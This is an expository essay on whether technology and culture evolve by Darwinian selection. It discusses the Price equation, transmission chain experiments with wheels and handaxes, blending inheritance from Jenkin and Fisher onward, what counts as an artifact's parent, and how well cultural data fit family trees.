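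Now suppose that people copy every design once and improve each copy by 1.25. The copies have quality 2.25, 3.25, 4.25 and 5.25, and their average is again 3.75. The average rises by the same amount, but the selection term is zero. Selection could even have worked against quality. If two people copy the worst design, one copies each of the middle two and nobody copies the best, the selection term is −0.75. The average still rises by 1.25 if every copier improves the design by 2.

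If people in the first workshop keep following the same rule for several generations, and settle ties at random, the selection term falls from 0.75 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and then to zero. By that point every design descends from the original best one and all four are identical. The transmission term stays at 0.5 throughout. Real inventors do not all make the same improvement, and their different attempts give selection new variation to act on.

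The equation is true of any population in which descent can be traced, but it does not predict the next generation. Nettle accepts that it is a tautology but thinks it is still useful, because the change in the average alone does not show which term produced it. The equation also does not explain why some designs had more copies, so a positive covariance does not by itself meet Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement.

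### Nettle's three simulations

In genetic evolution, the transmission term is usually close to zero. As Nettle explains, cells copy DNA faithfully whatever it codes for, and mutations are random with respect to usefulness. When a population of animals becomes steadily better suited to swimming, biologists can reasonably infer selection. But learners forget, tidy up and deliberately change what they learn, so the same inference fails for culture.

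Nettle illustrated this with three simulations of singing. Each ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and each new singer learned from five members of the previous generation. The trait was the entropy of a singer's style, which measures how hard it is to predict the next note. High-entropy songs have many different intervals and note lengths and few repeated phrases. Low-entropy songs are easier to learn and sing, so a steady fall in entropy looks like an improvement in design.

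In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who reproduced what they heard without changing its average entropy, so selection made the songs simpler. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot a few details and filled the gaps with something more predictable, so the songs became simpler without selection. In the third, selection favoured complexity throughout because singers with complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that entropy fell anyway.

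The three graphs of average entropy look almost identical. A historian with only a record of the songs could not tell which process had occurred, nor could a curator with only a museum's pots, which get thinner over the centuries. To tell selection from transmission, researchers need to know who learned from whom and what each learner changed.

Laboratory experiments can allow selection while preventing alteration, or the reverse. Nettle compares two such studies of music. MacCallum and colleagues let members of the public choose between computer-generated tunes but did not let them alter the tunes. Ravignani and Delgado passed rhythms along chains of people, which allowed alteration but no selection, because everyone in a chain has exactly one successor. In both studies the music changed towards features common in human musical traditions.

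Chains of this kind have also produced grammatical regularities and features of verse. Nettle takes this to suggest that transmission may account for most features of culture. The experiments show that these regularities and verse features can arise without selection, but because they exclude selection, they cannot show how strong it is when people have many models to choose from. Nettle also cites Eriksson and Coultas's experiments with disgusting stories, where transmission and selection both favoured the more disgusting ones.

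### The wheel experiment

These examples involve songs and stories, which learners often change unintentionally. The objection from foresight applies more naturally to tools. If people improve tools mainly because they understand them, people who make better tools should also understand them better.

Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this in Lille in 2019. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, because closer weights make it easier to spin, and on how they are balanced, because off-centre weights can give it a better start. French students each had five attempts to make the wheel as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, and everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

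In the 14 chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the average wheel speed rose from about 124 metres an hour on the first person's last attempt to about 146 on the fifth person's. The maximum was about 154. After their attempts, participants judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5, so the wheels improved without a measurable gain in understanding.

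In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. This did not make the wheels improve noticeably faster. Most of the theories participants received were incomplete or irrelevant. Those who read about only one of the two physical principles became better at questions about that principle and worse at questions about the other.

Many participants placed the weights where they would help the wheel start, so they had some useful intuitions from the beginning, and the experiment does not show that they searched blindly. There was also no selection between participants, since each had only one successor. Any selection was between settings, because a participant could return to a fast setting and abandon a slow one. In a Price equation, all the improvement counts as transmission if the population is the participants, but some of it can count as selection if the population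 is the settings.

### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that most explanations of technological progress emphasise social skills such as teaching and imitation but neglect technical ones, including the ability to reason about physical objects. They and their colleagues in Lyon suspected that the Lille test had missed a real gain in understanding.

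*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* criticized the test's answer options. For each pair, participants could choose one wheel, the other, or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. People who assumed that all three answers would be about equally common might have lost a third of the marks. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel and replaced the test with two longer ones without that option. In the new experiment, understanding rose along with speed.

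The flaw in the Lille test probably matters less than it seems. It would have lowered the scores of both the first and last people in a chain, so it cannot by itself explain why scores did not rise. It would, however, have made a small rise harder to detect.

A third group, in Gothenburg, dropped the "no difference" option too. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) tested 90 participants, and the wheels again became faster along the chains. Scores on the test of paired wheels rose slightly but did not correlate with wheel speed. The researchers also graded, from 0 to 4, the theories that participants wrote for their successors. These improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed because participants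 had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them.

Better theories may result from faster wheels rather than cause them, because someone who inherits a fast wheel can see which settings work and describe them. In Gothenburg, participants also read the previous person's theory, so the theories may have improved by accumulation along the chain.

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tried to settle the question of cause by controlling what participants could understand. Their two experiments involved 900 people in total, again in chains of five. One group adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Another adjusted four unlabelled sliders, which earned the same payoffs as the weights but gave no hint of a physical object. For the remaining group, they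 scrambled the payoffs so that each setting had a fixed but random value. These participants had nothing to understand, because they could not infer a setting's value from the values of similar settings.

Payoffs still rose along the chains in all three groups. In the first experiment, where one attempt could earn at most 40 pence, the average rose by about 1.2 pence per generation with the wheel, 1.6 with the ordinary sliders and 1.3 with the scrambled ones. People who had a pattern to discover earned more overall, but part of their advantage was accidental, because many participants began by putting all four sliders at the same distance from the centre, and a balanced wheel always rolls. The second experiment removed that part by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels. People with a pattern to discover still did better, mostly because of gains in the first three generations.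 Seeing the wheel itself gave no further benefit in either experiment.

The scrambled sliders are the clearest evidence that improvement does not require foresight, because nobody could have predicted which changes would help, and progress depended on keeping the ones that did. Participants still had to want a higher payoff and recognise one when they saw it. The results also partly support the Lyon group, since people found good solutions sooner when there was something to reason about.

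All these experiments gave participants a device that already existed and had a best setting. Saral and colleagues note that inventing new kinds of technology may be different, because inventors combine parts from separate fields or find new uses for old solutions. Högberg and colleagues object that participants chose settings on a computer and that many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. A hunter who makes bows, by contrast, spends years handling the materials. Even so, Saral and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that Hadza bow makers in Tanzania have only a limited grasp of how the relevant variables affect a bow's efficiency.

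Understanding may matter most when circumstances change. People who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, often follow an inherited routine without knowing what each step is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that such a routine works only while the situation stays the same. If a material runs out, someone who knows the purpose of the step can find a substitute.

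Technical reasoning could also affect heredity. In another experiment from the Lyon group, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, 2022) passed on only partial or degraded information about a physical system. The system still improved, and people's solutions became more alike over the generations. This resembles cultural attraction towards a single form, set here partly by physics. Such convergence would leave selection few inherited differences to act on.

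### Blind variation inside thinking

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that foresight itself depends on a process like natural selection. He argued that every real gain in knowledge requires ways to produce variations, select among them consistently, and keep the ones selected. He called the variations "blind", meaning that whoever produces them does not yet know which will succeed. They need not all be equally likely.

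Thinkers seem to do better than blind trial and error because they can test ideas in their heads, where failures do little harm. Campbell thought that such shortcuts were products of earlier blind variation and selection. For example, an animal that can see a wall does not have to walk into it to find it, but its eyes evolved by that process.

In the workshop with four designs, each copier improved the design by 0.5. Suppose each copier first imagined three versions, which would change the design's quality by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and then built the best one. The three versions average no improvement, so the whole gain came from choosing between them. Now suppose the three versions would add 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They average an improvement of 0.3, so choosing the best one added only 0.2. The Price equation for finished designs puts the full 0.5 in the transmission term in both cases.

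Campbell's account can explain almost any result. In the experiments by Saral and colleagues, people who knew they were adjusting a wheel tended to put the weights in sensible places on their first attempt. A follower of Campbell could say that they had learned through earlier blind trials, perhaps as children, how objects roll. That may be true, but unless someone can identify those trials, the account fits whatever the participants do.

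Choosing the best of three ideas is not yet natural selection in Lewontin's sense, because the ideas have no offspring. An inventor who develops the best idea into several new ones, chooses again, and repeats this many times would come closer. Even then, the evolving population would be the ideas in one person's head. Whether pots evolve by selection in the village would still depend on which pots people copy.

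### What foresight leaves for selection to explain

Defenders of the Darwinian view can reply, as Godfrey-Smith does, that blindness is not one of the minimal conditions. The workshop example supports them, because selection accounted for 0.75 of the 1.25 rise even though every copier improved every design on purpose.

This reply shows that selection and foresight can occur together, but not that selection explains much. For Nettle, Darwin's distinctive insight was that design could arise even if the transmission term were zero. Lamarck had attributed design to changes that organisms made to meet their needs. A culture whose tools improved almost entirely through their makers' changes could meet Lewontin's conditions and still fit Lamarck's theory better than Darwin's. Nettle would therefore reserve "Darwinian" for cases where selection is a prominent part of the explanation for design, though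 the fact that learners change what they receive would not by itself rule out the word.

A broader version of the objection holds that psychology explains even the selection term. If thin pots spread because cooks like them, the cooks' preferences may be the real explanation, and talk of selection adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about memes, but it also notes that biologists need detailed knowledge of local conditions and anatomy to say why one organism is fitter than another. Nobody concludes from this that selection explains nothing in biology. The worry is stronger if people's preferences keep changing, because each episode may then need its own history, and there may be no general theory to find.

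Selection can also determine which designs people start improving. Without it, a copier in the workshop starts on average from a design of quality 2.5 and brings it to 3. When people copy better designs more often, the average copier starts from 3.25 and reaches 3.75 with the same skill. This advantage may matter most once a technology is already good, when most changes make it worse. In the chains run by Saral and colleagues, late participants tried to improve on what they had inherited, but their first attempts were often worse. They didn't understand the design well enough to tell which small changes would still help, and further progress depended on discarding the failures.

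## Does blending destroy the variation that selection needs?

Selection can discard failures only while designs differ. But people who learn from several teachers may settle on a compromise, and if everyone does so, the differences shrink. Biologists call this blending inheritance, where an offspring's trait is the average of its sources' traits. Gabora (2011) compares it to mixing black and white paint, since nobody can recover the black or white from the grey. Darwin faced this problem with animals and plants, and critics now raise it against the idea that culture evolves by selection.

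### Jenkin's objection to Darwin

In *The Origin of Species*, his anonymous 1867 review of Darwin's book, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin accepted that selection can improve features that vary in every individual, such as the length of a hare's legs. He doubted that selection could do much with a "sport", a rare individual with a new feature, such as a hare that saves its life by burrowing.

Suppose 10,000 out of every million newborn animals survive to breed, and one of the million is twice as likely to survive as the rest. Its chance is still only one in fifty. If it does survive, it has to mate with an ordinary animal, so its young have about half its advantage, its grandchildren a quarter and its great-grandchildren an eighth. After a few more generations the advantage is too small to notice. Jenkin conceded that if all the descendants kept the full advantage, they would soon replace the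 other animals, but he thought ordinary experience contradicted this.

Jenkin illustrated the argument with a racist story in which a white sailor becomes king of an island of Black people, and his supposedly superior qualities fade from his descendants. *Darwin and the White Shipwrecked Sailor* (2024) contends that later scholars read blending inheritance into the review. But Jenkin's argument depends on his statement that a sport's young would be "intermediate between the average individual and the sport".

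The University of Utah's *Jenkin's "swamping" argument*, a reading guide for students, credits A. S. Davis with finding an error in the argument in 1871. Jenkin's figures do contain one. If 10,000 survivors produce a million young, each couple has 200, but Jenkin gave the sport (the individual with the new advantage) and its mate only 100. If one in a hundred young survives, even an ordinary couple with 200 young leaves two survivors. The sport's descendants therefore at least double in number each generation at first, while the advantage of each one halves. The total advantage does not shrink, so a sport can still raise the population's average slightly. Blending does prevent any descendant from inheriting the whole advantage, and it makes the population more uniform.

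### Fisher's calculation

Darwin had noticed the second effect long before Jenkin's review. In notes from 1842 he called free crossing a "great agent in producing uniformity in any breed". In *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out how fast this happens. He measured variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

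Let x and y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the mean. Under blending, their offspring differs from it by (x + y)/2. The variance among offspring is therefore the average of

(x² + 2xy + y²) / 4.

The averages of x² and y² equal the parents' variance, V. If parents pair at random, the positive and negative values of xy cancel out. That leaves (V + V)/4, or V/2, so the variance halves each generation.

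If a population with blending inheritance keeps the same variance, half of that variance must be new in each generation, and less than a thousandth can be more than ten generations old. Fisher concluded that almost every individual would have to be a mutant, and that selection would have to act on a new variation at once, before it faded.

Biology escaped the problem because genes do not blend. Wimsatt (2002), in *Using False Models to Elaborate Constraints on Processes*, illustrates blending with beakers of red and clear water. Mixing a red beaker with a clear one and dividing the result gives two pink beakers, and mixing those gives only more pink. In the inheritance that Gregor Mendel discovered in peas, a hybrid instead carries one "red" factor and one "clear" factor, both intact, and passes on one or the other. Two hybrids therefore produce, on average, one red and one clear offspring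 for every two hybrid offspring. The original types keep coming back, and the variance does not decline, apart from the effects of selection and chance. Fisher calculated that chance alone would take about 1.4 million generations to halve the variance in a population of a million.

### Learning from two teachers

The same calculation applies to culture. Suppose each new potter picks two established potters at random, aims for the average of their wall thicknesses, and misses by a random amount. If V is the variance in thickness among the teachers and s is the variance of the misses, the variance among the new potters is

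V(next) = V/2 + s.

Suppose V starts at 16, so that a typical pot is about 4 millimetres thicker or thinner than average. If potters never miss, the variance falls to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, and the pots soon become nearly identical. If s is 4, the variance falls to 12, 10 and 9, and settles at 8, where averaging removes 4 in each generation and the misses add 4 back. In general, the variance settles at 2s.

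In 1985 Boyd and Richerson used a more general version of this model to answer the objection from blending. Genetic mutations are too rare to replace half the variance in every generation, but people often misremember and miscopy things. *Model 8*, an online tutorial, simulates their model. A thousand people each learn from five members of the previous generation, starting from a variance of 1. Without errors, everyone ends up with the same value. When learners misjudge each teacher with an error variance of 0.5, the population's variance settles at about 0.125. This level equals e/(n − 1), where e is the error variance and n is the number of teachers, so people who consult more teachers end up more alike.

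Boyd and Richerson's other answer was that a learner's teachers often resemble each other. If r is the correlation between the two teachers, averaging leaves (1 + r)/2 of the variance instead of half. With r = 0.5 and s = 4, the potters' variance stays at 16 indefinitely, because averaging leaves 12 and the misses restore 4. Jenkin had thought it very unlikely that similar individuals would mate with each other. Wimsatt remarks that Jenkin was "not too observant of his own society", and that such matching is even easier for cultural traits because people can see them.

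Teachers may also be alike because they live in the same place. Suppose there are two villages of equal size, and everyone makes walls 6 millimetres thick in one and 14 millimetres thick in the other. The overall variance is 16. If potters learn only from their neighbours, it remains 16 however many teachers each of them has. If each potter instead learns from two teachers chosen at random from both villages, a quarter of the next generation will make 6-millimetre walls, half 10-millimetre and a quarter 14-millimetre, and the variance will fall to 8.

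### What the noise costs

Noise keeps the pots varied, but it does not preserve the differences that averaging removes. In the example with two random teachers and s = 4, half of the variance at equilibrium is fresh noise. A typical potter misses her target by about 2 millimetres, while pots typically differ from the population average by only 2.8 millimetres.

Suppose one potter makes pots with walls 4 millimetres thinner than average, and they heat unusually well. Under blending, her pupils' walls will be only 2 millimetres thinner on average, and their pupils' walls 1 millimetre. As with the sport, more people share each smaller difference, so her design can still shift the average. But selection cannot preserve her original design and build on it. This matters most when intermediate designs fail. For example, a key made by averaging the notches of two working keys would probably open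 neither lock.

Blending also weakens selection's effect on average thickness. If each millimetre of thinness always attracts the same proportion of extra pupils, the selection term in the Price equation is proportional to the variance, so it is half as large at a variance of 8 as at 16. Because so much of the variation has to be new, any bias in how people produce it matters more. Fisher made this point about mutation, and it applies even more to potters, who often change their pots on purpose.

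The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that a useful behaviour might disappear into an "averaged mish-mash". *Model 8* suggests that cultural selection may be strong enough to act before blending removes the variation. Selection would have to act quickly, because three rounds of averaging two random teachers remove seven-eighths of the original variance, and a round of learning can be much shorter than a human generation.

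Averaging can also be useful. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith (2020), in *Cultural Inheritance in Generalized Darwinism*, quote Richerson and Boyd's suggestion that cultural transmission may be so noisy that blending prevents variation from "growing disastrously large". In the potters' case, if everyone had only one teacher, a noise variance of 4 would raise the total variance from 16 to 20, 24, 28 and so on without limit. Whether blending helps or harms therefore depends on how noisy copying is.

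### Copying handaxes

Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, measured this copying noise in tool size, using the example of the Acheulean handaxe, a stone tool that early humans made for more than a million years. People usually cannot see a difference in length of less than about 3%, so even someone trying to copy a handaxe exactly will make it slightly too large or too small. These errors accumulate when each person copies the previous person's handaxe.

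The researchers asked 200 people, in 20 chains of ten, to resize a picture of a handaxe on an iPad until it matched the previous person's. Each chain began with a picture 10 centimetres high. The picture to be resized started out larger than that in half of the chains and smaller in the other half. The typical copying error was 3.43%. As the model predicted, the sizes in different chains diverged at about the rate that errors of this size would produce. The average size should have stayed the same, but it rose in the chains where people had to shrink the picture, perhaps because they stopped shrinking it too soon.

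Kempe and colleagues then compared the model with measurements of 2,601 handaxes from 21 sites in five countries, between 1.5 and 0.3 million years old. The standard deviation of their lengths was 30% of the mean. At the error rate from the experiment, the variation among separate chains of copying would exceed that in under 200 generations, or about 4,000 years. To match the handaxes over 1.2 million years, the error would have to be about twenty times smaller.

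Something must have kept the size of handaxes within limits. Kempe and colleagues suggest that handaxes had to fit the hand, that the drift itself may have been a kind that stabilises variation, or that people learned the right size by using the tools rather than by copying. *The acheulean handaxe* considers whether handaxe-making was partly genetic, and argues that a fixed function cannot explain the stability because copying errors are inevitable. This seems to dismiss function too quickly, since people could have corrected or abandoned a handaxe that was awkward to hold, whatever caused the error.

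The experiment does not show whether people blend, because each participant had only one handaxe to copy. But if its random copying error of 3.43% were the only source of new variation, the formula for two teachers predicts that the standard deviation would settle at about 5% of the mean, far below the 30% among real handaxes. Sustaining 30% would require an error of about 21%. Real toolmakers surely made larger errors than people resizing a picture, because stone is hard to shape. They also lived too far apart in place and time for most of them to have learned from one another. Real handaxes thus varied less than separate chains of copying would predict, but more than random averaging would allow if perceptual error were the only source of new variation.

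### Averaging and combining

Someone who learns from several people can combine parts of their designs instead of averaging them. If a potter copies one teacher's handle and another teacher's spout, both parts survive intact, and her pupils can copy either one without the other. Three handles and four spouts make twelve possible pots, and if potters combine them at random, no handle or spout tends to become rarer. Sexual reproduction recombines genes in much the same way. Combining parts merges lineages, which makes descent harder to trace, but it does not reduce variation as averaging does.

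Variants can be averaged only on a common scale, such as wall thickness or, for two similarly built AI models, their weights (the numbers that determine how each model responds). Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith note that a pianist can mix two styles of playing but cannot mix a style of playing with a way of cooking. Even where a mixture is possible, it may not be an average. They describe someone who acts 70% in line with right-wing politics and 30% in line with left-wing politics. This person might take a position between the two on every issue, which would be blending. Or the person might take the right-wing position on seven issues out of ten and the left-wing position on the other three, in which case every position survives unchanged. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith's "adaptive blending", in which people use each approach where it works better, resembles the second case.

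Observers cannot always tell whether variants have blended or separate variants have been mixed. *Model 8* gives the example of someone who grows up in Britain, moves to the United States and ends up with a transatlantic accent. Each vowel may have shifted to a midpoint, or the person may pronounce some words the British way and others the American way. People similarly mistook the inheritance of height for blending because children's heights look like blends of their parents' heights, but many separate genes produce them.

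Learners may also move away from the average of what they were taught. In Henrich and Boyd's model of beliefs about the moon, a learner whose teachers disagreed would soon drift towards one of the two extremes. Cultural attraction can therefore keep two forms distinct even when people learn from holders of both.

Blending clearly does not erase all cultural differences, since the world has thousands of languages and religions. This variety alone does not rule out blending, because constant noise could produce it too. But as Wimsatt points out, people pass on complex and diverse traditions over many generations with little change, which would not be possible if the traditions blended. For example, a child who hears two languages at home does not grow up speaking an average of them.

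The objection is therefore strongest for traits that vary along a scale and that people learn from many dissimilar teachers, with no favoured form that learners tend to return to. The wall thickness of pots made in a single village is a good candidate. The objection is weaker when learners follow one teacher or stay within one tradition, and it hardly applies to traits with no midpoint, such as the choice between two words or two knots. Many artifacts have both kinds of trait, such as a pot's wall thickness, which a potter may average across her teachers, and whether it has a lid, which she cannot average.

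## Do artifacts have parents and lines of descent?

In the village examples, a pot's parent is the pot that its maker copied. Selection needs parents of some kind, because without them nobody could say which designs left more offspring. But a finished pot or hammer does nothing to produce another. A smith makes a new hammer out of fresh iron, often without looking at an old one.

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, begins with a common-sense idea of reproduction, in which particular earlier individuals are mainly responsible for the existence of a new individual of the same broad kind. By this standard a hammer is not the smith's offspring, because hammers and smiths are different kinds of thing. It could be the offspring of another hammer if that hammer did enough to shape it, as an old hammer plausibly does when a smith measures it and forges another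 to match. If the smith instead works out from scratch what weight of iron would drive a nail, the new hammer has no parent.

### Scaffolded reproduction

Some accounts of reproduction would exclude hammers. The philosopher James Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, bases his account of evolution on "reproducers", units in which heredity and development go together. He requires parents to contribute matter to their offspring, as a strawberry plant does when it sends out a runner that becomes a new plant. Hammers usually fail this requirement because a new hammer contains no iron from the one it was modeled on.

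Godfrey-Smith thinks this requirement is too strict, because retroviruses such as HIV do not meet it. A retrovirus causes the cell it infects to copy the viral genes into the cell's own DNA. The cell later builds new virus particles from its own materials, and none of the parent's matter ends up in them except by accident. Yet retroviruses clearly evolve by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of copying formal reproduction, because the parent determines the form of its offspring without supplying their matter.

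He also sorts reproducers by how much of their reproduction they carry out themselves, a classification that *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, can reproduce with its own machinery and has no parts that can do the same. A collective reproducer has parts that also reproduce. Humans are collective reproducers because their cells divide, and lichens, which are partnerships of fungi and algae, may be too. Scaffolded reproducers rely on outside machinery. They include viruses and individual genes, which cannot copy themselves without the rest of the cell.

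If hammers reproduce at all, they are scaffolded reproducers, made by a smith and her forge much as viruses are made by a cell. Their passivity therefore doesn't rule out reproduction, but the smith must carry differences from the old hammer over to the new one. She does this if she makes a longer head whenever her model has a longer head. The model is not the parent if she would make the same head from any model, even if she looked at it throughout.

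Some cases are unclear in biology as well. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type fold in the same wrong way. It reshapes existing proteins without creating new ones, so Godfrey-Smith considers it a very dubious case of reproduction. Regrinding an old axe to match a neighbour's is much the same, because it reshapes an existing axe without making a new one.

### The object, the plan or the skill

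An experienced smith may work from memory or from a drawing, so the parent of her next hammer could be her last hammer, the drawing or her own skill. One way to find out is to change one of these, keep the others the same, and see whether the next hammer changes. For example, if someone chips her last hammer and the next one comes out as usual, the last hammer was not the parent. If someone redraws the handle and the new handle matches the changed drawing, the drawing was the parent.

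Whether an artifact has parents depends on how people make it. If an apprentice copies a finished pot, including its dents, the pot is a parent of the copy. A foundry may instead use one wooden pattern to cast a thousand hammer heads. These castings are siblings, and a dent in one has no effect on the others. If customers like them and the foundry casts another thousand, the new castings are also offspring of the pattern, not of the first batch. A casting becomes a parent only if someone copies it, as a rival firm might. The pattern's line continues when someone carves a copy of it, which may happen once in a decade.

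These ways of counting give very different populations. There may be millions of hammers but only a few dozen patterns, and the patterns reproduce far less often than the foundry makes hammers. Anyone who claims that hammers evolve by selection has to say which population they mean.

A line of descent can sometimes run through both the object and the skill. Godfrey-Smith points out that in many ferns, parents and offspring look nothing alike. The leafy fern releases spores, which grow into small, flat plants, and the sex cells of these plants produce leafy ferns again. A botanist can trace the line from leafy fern to leafy fern or from flat plant to flat plant. Similarly, a person can learn how to make a hammer by observing one, then use that knowledge to make another. Either the hammer or the knowledge can serve as the starting point, as long as differences survive the whole cycle.

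But sometimes the finished hammer isn't part of the copying process. Engineers copy drawings from earlier drawings, and a master can teach an apprentice without a finished hammer. The line of descent then runs through drawings or skills alone, and the hammers are only its products.

### Branches that grow together

An artifact may have several sources, even when each is easy to identify. In his textbook *Anthropology* (1948), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber wrote that the branches of the tree of culture keep growing back together after they divide, unlike those of the tree of life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the same contrast in an essay on the typewriter keyboard. Biological lineages that have separated stay separate, he wrote, whereas people constantly take things from other traditions, as Europeans did when they learned about maize and potatoes from Native Americans.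 Gould thought that comparisons between biological evolution and technological change had done more harm than good.

Borrowing of this kind is horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between contemporaries or separate lineages instead of from parent to offspring. It raises two problems that are easy to confuse. The historical problem is that if lineages merge, a family tree may misrepresent where a design came from. The problem for selection is that a new design that draws on many old ones may not resemble any of them enough for heredity to work. Most of the evidence is about the historical problem.

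### Cornets and psalteries

The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge had collected cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets, for decades and had studied their history, so he could compare a family tree of cornets with what he already knew. Makers created the cornet in the 1820s by combining valves with the post horn.

*Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, describes how Eldredge began by arranging 36 cornets on a tree using 17 features. The result looked more like a bush, with bursts in which the same features turned up on many branches. The known history shows that this happened because when one maker introduced an improvement, others could adopt it immediately, even for designs older than the improvement. A tree can only show a borrowed feature as several separate inventions, or place two cornets together as close relatives when one maker had merely copied a part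 from the other.

In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead of a tree, with links between the branches. They drew a tree with one method, used another to suggest links, and kept only the links supported by at least one feature in a third analysis. *Cornets* doubts that anyone else could repeat this procedure. That is a reason to distrust particular links, but the case against the tree rests on borrowing that historians already knew about.

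The same paper contained a tree of Baltic psalteries, which are plucked string instruments, similar to zithers, that Baltic, Finnic and Slavic peoples play. The oldest come from medieval Novgorod in north-western Russia, and the tree did not show which people's later instruments were closest to them. In *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History*, Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora (2012) returned to this question with 15 instruments, two of them medieval. They recorded 80 physical attributes and 20 symbolic ones, such as signs of sacred or ritual meaning, and linked each instrument to those most similar to it.

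The two sets of attributes gave different histories. The history based on construction mostly grouped the instruments by their makers' language family and linked the Baltic ones to the Estonian ones. The history based on symbolism followed geography more closely and linked the Baltic instruments to the Slavic ones but not to the Estonian ones. Veloz and colleagues suggest that makers learned construction from masters who spoke their language, while symbols spread between neighbours as decoration. A psaltery could therefore have one parent for its construction and another for its symbols.

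When the researchers gave symbolism three-quarters of the weight, the medieval instruments moved from the Baltic group to the Finnic one. This fits evidence that many Finnic people lived in medieval Novgorod. But the conclusion depends on a weighting the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that a map of similarities is not a record of descent.

### How well trees fit

Musical instruments could be unusual. In *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities*, Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006) asked whether cultural data in general fit trees worse than biological data do. They used the retention index, which measures fit from 0 to 1.

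Suppose there are six styles of pot, three of them with lids. On the simplest possible history, the lid appeared once and all three styles inherited it, which takes one change. If all six styles had split from one lidless source at the same moment, each lidded style would have gained its lid separately, which takes three. Now suppose that the best tree for the pots' features as a whole puts two lidded styles side by side and the third on a distant branch. This tree needs two changes. The index is the proportion of the avoidable changes that the tree avoids:

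(3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5.

With many features, researchers add up the changes for all of them before dividing.

Collard and colleagues compared 21 biological datasets, on animals from bees to seals, with 21 cultural ones, including Neolithic pottery, arrowheads and other stone points, early Christian doctrines and puberty rites. The biological scores averaged 0.61 and the cultural ones 0.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that borrowing and merging had always mattered more in culture than branching.

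Their biological average, though, combines two rather different kinds of data. Sorting their published scores gives this comparison:

| Kind of data | Datasets | Average index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal DNA | 10 | 0.51 | 0.35–0.94 |
| Animal anatomy and behaviour | 11 | 0.69 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Culture | 21 | 0.59 | 0.42–0.78 |

Morrison's *Are phylogenetic patterns the same in anthropology and biology?* similarly found that cultural data fitted trees about as well as genetic data did, but worse than data on organisms' visible features. In a blog post, *Are genotype or phenotype data more tree-like?* (2014), he put the average fit at about 0.5 for genetic data and 0.7 for anatomical data. He concluded that borrowing had been important in the history of artifacts and that networks would describe that history better than trees.

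The low scores for DNA show that the index does not measure merging alone, even though the visible features of animals may seem a fairer comparison because archaeologists also record visible features. DNA has only four letters, so the same change can easily happen twice in separate species, which lowers the score even if no lineages ever merged. *African harps as units of cultural evolution* lists other reasons why a feature may not fit a tree of instruments. Makers may have gone back to an older form, invented the same thing independently or responded to similar materials and musical styles, or the researchers may have recorded the feature wrongly. Tree-building methods cannot reliably tell any of these from borrowing.

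A high score does not prove descent by branching either. Californian basketry scored 0.71, well above the cultural average, but a study of the region found that similarities between baskets matched the distances between groups more closely than the relationships between their languages, which suggests that groups borrowed from their neighbours. Turkmen carpet designs scored only 0.44, yet a study of that region concluded that the designs descended mainly by branching. If both studies are right, the tradition with more borrowing received the higher score.

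Borrowing can produce a neat tree if people borrow mainly from their neighbours. Neighbouring groups then share more features than distant ones, and a tree-building program groups them as if they shared a recent ancestor. Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021), in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, cite a tree of football codes that placed Canadian football close to the American varieties, although it came from rugby union. *The treeness of the tree of historical trees of life* built a tree from published diagrams of evolution and attributes its score of 0.83 to scholars' inheritance of ideas from their predecessors, while granting that ideas also pass between contemporaries. This reasoning is hard to accept because borrowing can also produce a neat tree.

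### Invention by combination

A cornet with a valve adopted from a rival maker still descends mainly from earlier cornets, but other inventions have no obvious main ancestor. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies arise mainly by combining existing ones, which were themselves combinations. In his view, no series of small changes to a piston engine would have produced a jet engine.

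In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) measured how often United States patents from 1790 to 2010 combined technologies. Patent examiners describe what is new in each invention with one or more technology codes. The laser, for example, combined highly reflective cavities, materials that intensify light, and a supply of light at specific wavelengths. Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but the proportion has since fallen to about 12%.

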